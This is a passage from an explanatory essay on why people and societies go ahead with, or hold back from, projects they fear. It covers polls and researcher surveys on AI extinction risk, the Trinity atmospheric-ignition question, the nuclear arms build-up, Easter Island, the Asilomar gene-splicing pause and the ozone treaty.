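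Participants sensibly gave more to dangers that money could reduce a lot, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple formula the researchers fitted to the first experiment, participants gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight it should have had, and the effectiveness of the money about four-fifths. The mistake persisted when the researchers described each danger by the chance of surviving it, and when they told participants how many times the full budget would multiply that chance. However, 59 percent of people failed the check in the second version, so many probably found it confusing.

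The mistake greatly lowers humanity's chance of survival only when the dangers are large. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a percentage point of extra safety against the first adds only about 4 percent more to its overall chance of survival than a point against the second. Someone who split the money evenly would do almost as well as someone who split it in the best way. The participants were laypeople dividing imaginary money among unnamed dangers, and Elga and colleagues want the experiment repeated with policymakers. Their result could explain why a society protects itself inefficiently, but not why it creates the danger.

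### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In 2026, pollsters have asked about AI more than any other possible cause of extinction. The share of Americans who seem worried depends heavily on the question, as four polls show: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a Politico poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026); a Yahoo News and YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026); and a poll by the magazine The Argument, discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

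| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

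A person can be concerned about a 1 percent chance without thinking the outcome likely, which helps explain the high figure in the first row. The last two questions are nearly the same, but one share is twice the other. The Argument's sample included only registered voters, unlike the other poll's, and the answer choices may have differed too. The two September polls also followed a week of alarming news, in which the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the conduct of AI companies.

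Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better idea of how opinion has changed. In 2023, YouGov found 46 percent of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 36 percent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent.

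Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent held this view, while 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey in February found a similar share, 63 percent, who thought it was too fast (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

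Fewer people want to stop AI development, and the share who do depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. A Quinnipiac University poll offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

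People can also want a slowdown without fearing extinction. One AP-NORC respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### What AI researchers estimate

The usual source for expert opinion is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 the team asked some participants one of three similar questions about extinction.

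| Outcome whose probability researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. In the last row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey, probably because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

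Something similar may have happened when YouGov asked Americans whether "a technology" would end the human race. Only 41 percent were concerned. In September 2026, larger shares of both liberals and conservatives worried about AI alone.

Researchers mention extinction far less often when surveys ask open questions. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a survey from University College London in which researchers named their own worries and mostly mentioned misinformation, job losses and surveillance. This is consistent with the median of 5 percent, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and mass unemployment a 60 percent chance may well mention only unemployment.

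Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but in November 2026 researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and opinions may have changed as a result. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

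Some individual estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates differ in their periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also in the news because they are high. At the other extreme, Field cites the AI pioneer Yann LeCun as believing the probability is effectively zero.

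### What a stated probability is worth

Respondents lose nothing by answering a survey about extinction inaccurately, so some may exaggerate or play down their fears. A bigger problem is that many people probably have no number in mind until someone asks for one.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the American public how likely human extinction is by 2100. Their typical answer was a few percent when they wrote a percentage, but far below one in a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in odds.

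Answers in the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that some people say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea. This may have affected the results of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 50.5 percent on average before the event began. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about that danger, and the question was about unimpeded AI development.

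A respondent can give a plausible number without feeling any fear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question from Grace's survey. Their typical answer fell between the researchers' median and mean, but that is not evidence that the models were afraid. A person who has read a lot about AI can also repeat a similar figure without having changed any plans because of it.

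The answers are therefore a better guide to who is worried than to how large the danger is. But they do count against the explanation that people keep developing AI because they think the danger is negligible. AI researchers who thought so should have given figures near zero, since they had little to gain from giving higher ones. Half of them gave 5 percent or more on the general question. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). However, Grace's team surveyed people who publish research, and few of them decide what the leading companies build.

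People's daily use of AI is weaker evidence of their beliefs about extinction than it may seem. SmarterArticles calls it strange that someone can read a warning of extinction and open a chatbot within the hour. But one person giving up chatbots would have almost no effect on the risk, so someone can sincerely fear extinction and still use them.

### How many people believe in the danger and want to stop

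The puzzle arises only if the same people hold both views. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and 48 percent wanted a pause. These add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent of respondents held both views, and at most 48 percent did. If the two answers were unrelated, about 30 percent would have held both. People who see a risk are presumably more likely to want a pause, so the true share is probably between 30 and 48 percent.

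Only 37 percent of respondents met a stricter definition of belief, calling the risk "significant" or humanity's destruction "almost certain". If they favored a pause at the same rate as everyone else, about 18 percent of Americans would both see a large danger and want a pause. That share cannot be higher than 37 percent.

Very few people make the danger a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2 percent did both. The poll predates the September warnings, and because it allowed only two issues, it could miss people for whom AI was a third serious worry. Even so, the group is small, and voters who care intensely about an issue have more influence on elections.

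Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already use AI the most. Jain expects opinion to change quickly once people are harmed, as he says it did after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Such a change would come too late to prevent extinction if extinction were the first harm people saw, but a smaller disaster might change opinion sooner.

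People may also give a danger low priority because they feel powerless. The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The polls therefore support only a weak version of the puzzle's premise. Most Americans want humanity to survive, see some danger from AI and would like its development to slow down. A large minority would pause it, but hardly anyone ranks AI as the most important issue. These figures cover only one country and one technology, and they are little guide to how people elsewhere see AI or how Americans would weigh a pause against serious drawbacks.

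### What people think others think

Worried people may keep quiet because they wrongly believe that few others share their worry, an error called pluralistic ignorance. The best evidence of this error about a global danger comes from climate change. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of their fellow citizens they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing, but the average guess was 43 percent. People guessed too low in every country.

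Ignorance alone does not explain the gap, because people with no idea might guess about half. People may also overstate their own generosity when they don't have to pay. If many of the 69 percent would not really pay, 43 percent could be a fairly good guess of how many people would, even though it is too low as a guess of how many say they would.

Asking people whether they support a policy avoids part of this problem, since they can back a law without promising their own money. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found in 2022 that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported various major climate policies, while Americans on average estimated that support at 37 to 43 percent.

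Correcting such mistakes can change behaviour a little. In a separate American study, Andre and colleagues gave participants money to divide between themselves and a climate charity. Those who first learned how many Americans try to fight global warming gave somewhat more.

Pollsters mostly ask people for their own opinions about AI, so the results don't show whether Americans know that nearly two-thirds of their fellow citizens think AI is developing too fast. The closest evidence comes from Politico's poll, in which about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone really believe it, while 26 percent thought they say so to make their products seem more powerful or important.

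## Cases in which a feared project went ahead

Historical cases show what people did about a danger, which polls don't measure. The best-known case is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might set the atmosphere on fire. The nuclear arms race that followed put people at risk for decades. Writers on societal collapse often also cite Easter Island, whose inhabitants supposedly ruined themselves by cutting down their last trees.

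### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of such a bomb to start fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether the heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion could spread around the world.

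A fusion reaction in the atmosphere could spread only if newly heated air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Hans Bethe, an expert on the fusion reactions in stars, did the calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and says he thinks Teller soon agreed. Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, remembers the matter as "a question only for a few hours".

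But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, had told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. In Serber's account, Oppenheimer telephoned Compton, who then talked about the danger, and it got into a document that went to Washington. Officials there noticed it from time to time and sent the question back. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) follows Compton's own memoir, in which Oppenheimer came by train to see him, and they discussed the danger at a lake in Michigan and agreed that they needed more experiments. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation.

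In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project continue only if the risk was below three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as one in three million, a ninth of that.

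Both figures are doubtful. Buck had no scientific training, and many of Compton's lines repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, not improbable. The calculation the physicists later wrote up also compares energy gained with energy lost, which gives a margin of safety but not a probability.

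If Compton did set a threshold of three in a million, he was willing to accept up to roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting future generations. Accepting any threshold above zero is incompatible with giving humanity's survival absolute priority, as his remark about the Nazis seems to do.

### What the physicists knew before the test

The United States tested the bomb on July 16, 1945, at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists relied on theory and could not prove that ignition was impossible. The fullest account of that theory is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data mentions an earlier report from 1943, but it is unclear whether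 the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before Trinity.

The three scientists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Even in a version of the calculation where nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they met, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. In their most worrying result, quoted by Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at a temperature far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned. The fire could spread only if that ratio dropped below 1. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect ignition, but admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going and recommended further work.

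Later research supported them. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. According to Restricted Data, igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

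The claim that the physicists knowingly took a serious risk rests mainly on an estimate attributed to Enrico Fermi. Daniel Ellsberg, who planned for nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that Fermi put the risk at about 10 percent. Ellsberg said Fermi had repeatedly checked the calculations but feared that they left out some effect. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a Future and Cosmos blog post about Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, repeats the remark behind the figure, in which Fermi reportedly said that ignition would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at "about ten percent".

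Before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The bets sound more like a joke than an estimate, and Hans Bethe said that Fermi offered them to relieve the tension. But some doubt remained. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the flash was so bright and lasted so long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

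David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in his 1947 history that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of ignition. But decades later he told Ellsberg that the physicists had never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. He could have meant both statements if the physicists treated a sufficiently small chance as zero.

Bethe went ahead because he believed he had ruled the danger out, while Compton may have tolerated a tiny risk. The case is therefore weak evidence that people will knowingly risk extinction. The scientists also noticed the danger without being asked to look for it, and checked it three years before the test.

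### Who decided, and who was told

A few physicists settled the question for everyone on Earth. According to Future and Cosmos, there is no record that they told an American president, although Serber's story of the document implies that some officials in Washington knew.

Adolf Hitler did hear about a similar danger. In 1942 his armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility. The Real News Network introduces its interview by claiming that Hitler ended the German project for this reason. Nautilus instead attributes the end of the project to German scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

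The race with Germany explains why many of the Allied physicists joined the project. If it had been their only reason, they would have stopped once they knew that Germany had no bomb. Ellsberg says that one of them, Joseph Rotblat, asked to leave after learning in late 1944 that British intelligence had found no German project. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. But everyone knew by May 8, 1945, that Germany had surrendered, and the others kept working until the test ten weeks later. One of them, a physicist named Wilson, wept when he told Ellsberg that he had never been able to justify staying.

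Competition with Germany therefore explains why the project began but not why it continued. The war against Japan gave the physicists another reason to finish, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Most of the physicists also weren't worried about igniting the air, because they thought Bethe had ruled it out.

The physicist Percy Bridgman objected to this way of deciding in 1946, before the first underwater test. He admitted that he was no expert on nuclear reactions, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "appears exceedingly weak". Restricted Data adds that Bridgman didn't really expect the world to end, but feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless.

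### The reaction that the designers left out

In 1954, American weapons designers made a serious mistake about a different reaction. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it released 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers thought only lithium-6 would contribute and lithium-7 would be inert, but in the explosion the lithium-7 produced tritium, which is a fuel for fusion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

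Such mistakes matter most when someone claims that a risk is tiny, because the claim may depend on a faulty calculation. If p is the calculated risk, f is the chance that the calculation is flawed, and q is the risk of disaster if it is, then

total risk = (1 − f) × p + f × q.

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at three in a million, the chance that the calculation is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a hundred. The total risk is then about 13 in a million, and 10 of the 13 come from the possibility of a flaw. A refined calculation that made the first figure a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to about 10 in a million. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the futurist Anders Sandberg developed this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

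The values of f and q here are guesses. Castle Bravo shows that excellent scientists can overlook a reaction, but not how often they do. Its calculation was also more vulnerable to error than the one about the air. The bomb's designers wanted the most accurate estimate possible, so leaving out a reaction changed the answer directly. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit, so they assumed that nitrogen reacted as often as it possibly could. A wrong reaction rate could not have invalidated that limit, though a process they hadn't thought of still could have.

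A second argument that doesn't rely on the same assumptions makes that less likely. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. He argued that reactions in the air would be less frequent than in a star, and that even the sun would take several million years to use up the carbon. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

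### Tens of thousands of warheads

Few people had heard of the ignition question before 1959, but the danger of nuclear war was public knowledge. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014) notes that people openly acknowledged a significant risk of hundreds of millions of deaths. President John F. Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that war would end mankind unless mankind ended war. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The number of warheads in the world peaked the following year, when the United States had about 23,000 and the Soviet Union about 40,000.

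Disbelief is therefore a poor explanation for the build-up if the danger is mass death, but it may be a better one if the danger is extinction. *The Doomsday Machine* describes a 1961 estimate by American military leaders that their war plan would kill about 600 million people, roughly a fifth of humanity. Scientists did not publish the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until 1983. Before then, a leader could expect mass death and still think that humanity would survive.

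Rivalry clearly influenced the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists advised the US government against a crash programme. Two of its members, Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole". President Harry Truman reportedly asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he told them to go ahead. Bethe had reasoned the same way during the war. Nautilus reports that he thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists had had the same idea.

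Fear of a rival can be based on bad information. Ellsberg writes that in 1961 the general in charge of American bombers believed the Soviet Union had a thousand long-range missiles, when it had four.

**Bureaucratic and commercial interest.** Ellsberg came to think that money mattered more than fear. He told The Real News Network that Boeing and Lockheed could not survive on civilian sales after 1945 and lobbied for military contracts, while the air force wanted a large industry to develop its weapons. In his account, only the Soviet Union had enough targets to justify such a force. He called the Cold War "to a very large extent" a marketing campaign for the aerospace industry. Some people therefore had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, yet its stockpile peaked higher than the American one. Its weapons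 designers and generals may have had similar interests.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the way survivors of Hiroshima shut down their feelings to keep functioning. He later applied it to people who lived with nuclear weapons and planned their use. Slovic's research on numbing concerns how little people feel about large numbers, whereas Lifton's idea is closer to denial, because people protect themselves by not feeling. Lifton's idea could plausibly explain how someone could calculate 600 million deaths and then carry on with ordinary life. But the same planner might have believed that the weapons would prevent the war, and we can't tell from Lifton's interviews which explanation is right.

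*The Doomsday Machine by Daniel Ellsberg*, an online review of the book, describes how Ellsberg repeatedly outlined a possible catastrophe to the officials responsible, who agreed with concern that it could happen, and then nothing changed. This pattern can occur without officials being numb to the danger. Because of secrecy, the people with a reason to care about the danger rarely knew the whole situation, and those who did could not fix it alone.

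### Weapons built for survival

Most of the people who built nuclear weapons thought they were making their countries safer. A country without nuclear weapons might be at the mercy of an enemy that had them, but an enemy that expects certain retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. In *Daniel Ellsberg Interview by Scott Horton, Hiroshima Day 2012* (Horton, 2012), Horton asked Ellsberg how he could have taken part. Ellsberg replied that secret intelligence had led him to expect a surprise attack from a Soviet leadership as reckless as Hitler, and that threatening retaliation seemed the only way to prevent it. He accepted the danger of that policy because the attack he expected seemed worse.

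People who accept the argument for deterrence believe that a country that wants to survive has to build the bomb. The argument has some support, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But deterrence can prevent many wars and still make the worst possible war far more destructive. It can therefore make each country safer in most years while adding to the danger for humanity.

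The size of the arsenals is harder to justify in this way. In the 1960s, the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Using 800 would raise the deaths to 39 percent and hardly affect the damage to industry. If only a tenth of the American weapons had survived a surprise attack, the United States would have needed 4,000 to be sure of delivering 400. Its arsenal peaked in the late 1960s at more than 31,000.

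Inference's *Striking Second First* summarises Ellsberg's view that American planners wanted to be able to strike first if war seemed imminent, destroying as many Soviet nuclear weapons as possible to limit the damage from the response. In his view, deterring a surprise attack was never their priority. According to Undark, this policy is why the United States wanted thousands of different nuclear weapons and why no president since Truman has promised not to use them first.

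A country that wants only to retaliate can stop building once enough of its weapons would survive an attack. But suppose two countries each want two warheads for every missile the other has, in order to destroy it, and each missile carries one warhead. If one country has 1,000 missiles, the other wants 2,000, so the first wants 4,000, and neither ever has enough. Both may be trying to protect their own citizens, but as in the race models, each makes the other less safe. Such forces also give both countries a reason to strike early in a crisis, before they lose their weapons.

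### The last tree on Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies in the Pacific about 3,500 kilometres from Chile. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1200 and found a forest of giant palms, but nearly all the trees had gone by the time Dutch ships came in 1722. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond described this as self-destruction, and wondered what the islander who cut down the last palm said while doing it. By his account, the islanders felled trees to clear fields and move their huge stone statues, until the soil eroded and they could no longer build large canoes. Famine and war followed, and the population fell from perhaps 15,000 or more to a few thousand.

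The trees did disappear, but later research has cast doubt on the rest of the story. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that rats, which came with the settlers, did much of the damage by eating the palm nuts before they could sprout. Many of the old nuts found on the island have tooth marks. The islanders also adapted to life without a forest by spreading broken rock over their gardens to hold moisture and add minerals. In 2024, researchers used satellite images to map these gardens and estimated that the gardens could have supported about 3,000 people, close to the number that early European visitors reported. If the population was never much larger, it could not have fallen far before Europeans arrived.

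In another 2024 study, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested for the collapse directly by sequencing the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. After a population crash, the survivors' descendants have fewer distinct ancestors, so they share more and longer stretches of DNA. The genomes showed no sign of a crash in the 1600s and were consistent with a small founding population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off about a third of the islanders and epidemics killed most of the rest. By 1877, only about 110 people were left.

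Fifteen genomes can rule out a severe collapse better than a modest decline, and they cannot show whether people went hungry. But the evidence is strong enough to remove Easter Island from the list of societies that knowingly destroyed themselves. It was a doubtful example even in Diamond's account, because he suggested that the forest may have shrunk too slowly for anyone to notice, in which case the islanders would have failed to see the danger.

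### How the explanations fare

| Explanation | Trinity test | Nuclear build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Fits Bethe, who thought ignition impossible | Fits badly for mass death, better for extinction |
| Accepted gamble | Fits Compton, if Buck's account is right | Fits leaders who thought disarming was more dangerous |
| Competition | Explains the start of the project but not its last ten weeks | Fits well, above all in the decision of 1950 |
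| Group procedures and lone actors | A few physicists decided for everyone | Secrecy and military interests kept most citizens out |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Little evidence, since Teller and Bethe acted at once | Fits officials who conceded a danger and left it alone |
| Denial and motivated reasoning | Little evidence | Possible, but hard to tell from sincere faith in deterrence |
| Weak feeling for large numbers | Little evidence | Possible, but hard to test |

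The build-up fits several explanations, and the documents rarely show how much each one contributed. The same general could fear the Soviet Union, want a bigger budget and avoid thinking about the victims. Many accounts also come from participants who spoke decades later and had reputations to defend. Bethe had reason to stress how certain he had been, and Ellsberg regretted his years as a planner and campaigned against the weapons.

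A clearer difference between the cases is that the physicists could largely answer their question with a calculation, and their worry faded once they had the answer. Kennedy had no way to calculate how likely a war was, and he could not remove the danger without Soviet help.

### Failures that leave no historian

Historians can study only the feared projects that humanity survived. If a hundred planets like Earth each tested an atomic bomb, and the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 1 percent, about 99 planets would survive. If the chance was 90 percent, about ten would. In both cases, every surviving historian would write that the test was safe. A reader of Restricted Data made this point in reply to someone who took comfort in the Earth's survival.

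The problem is less severe for nuclear war, because a war that killed a fifth of humanity would leave many people to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore some evidence about the risk, though not much. If the risk had been 1 percent in each of the 81 years since Hiroshima, humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding such a war. At 3 percent a year, it would still have had about an 8 percent chance. Nielsen warns against mistaking this pause for the end of the danger, and notes that on at least two occasions a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

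Evidence that doesn't depend on survival can avoid the problem. The measurements at Oak Ridge would have shown how readily nitrogen fuses whether or not anyone had tested a bomb, so physicists can be confident that Trinity was safe and not just lucky. But laboratory experiments can't measure the chance that a frightened leader will launch a nuclear attack.

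## Cases in which societies stopped or held back

Scientists, companies and governments have also postponed or given up projects that some of them feared. Few of these projects threatened extinction, but these cases show what people did when a danger was uncertain and somebody would lose something if the project stopped.

### A pause in gene splicing

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first conference on such hazards, held in 1973, to Mertz's plan. Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a practical way to make bacteria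 copy recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as giving bacteria DNA for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signers, although few people had more to gain from the technique. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

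The ban lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with rules for containment. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes these rules as the model for the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, first issued in 1976. Researchers then tested some of the fears. In one experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments.

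Several things made the pause easy. Few laboratories had the skills and materials, their leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on public money. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) recounts how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to issue guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. No company had a product to protect. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the technique had no practical applications yet, but predicted important ones. But Stanford was already thinking about money, since it applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause.

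The scientists gave up a few months of work they expected to resume. This is good evidence that researchers will delay a promising project because of a danger nobody has seen, but weak evidence that they would abandon one. The rules that followed may even have helped business. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that local regulations around Boston allowed the biotechnology industry to operate there.

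### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift up there, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The less ozone there is, the more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

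Producers of CFCs called the theory that these chemicals damage the ozone layer unproven. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop making CFCs if scientists showed that they were dangerous, but disputed the evidence for more than a decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were easy to find, but CFC use in refrigeration, foams and cleaning kept growing.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted so large a loss. In September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996.

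DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it had already done research on substitutes. The substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. A ban in one country would have helped foreign producers, but a treaty covering all producers would create a market for the substitutes. Self-interest could explain the company's change of mind, but the change also followed the discovery of the ozone hole, and the timing cannot show how much each contributed.

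The United States had reason to act even if other countries did not. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and cost it about $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Other countries could expect smaller benefits, and some might have left the cuts to the United States.

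### How trade restrictions changed the choice

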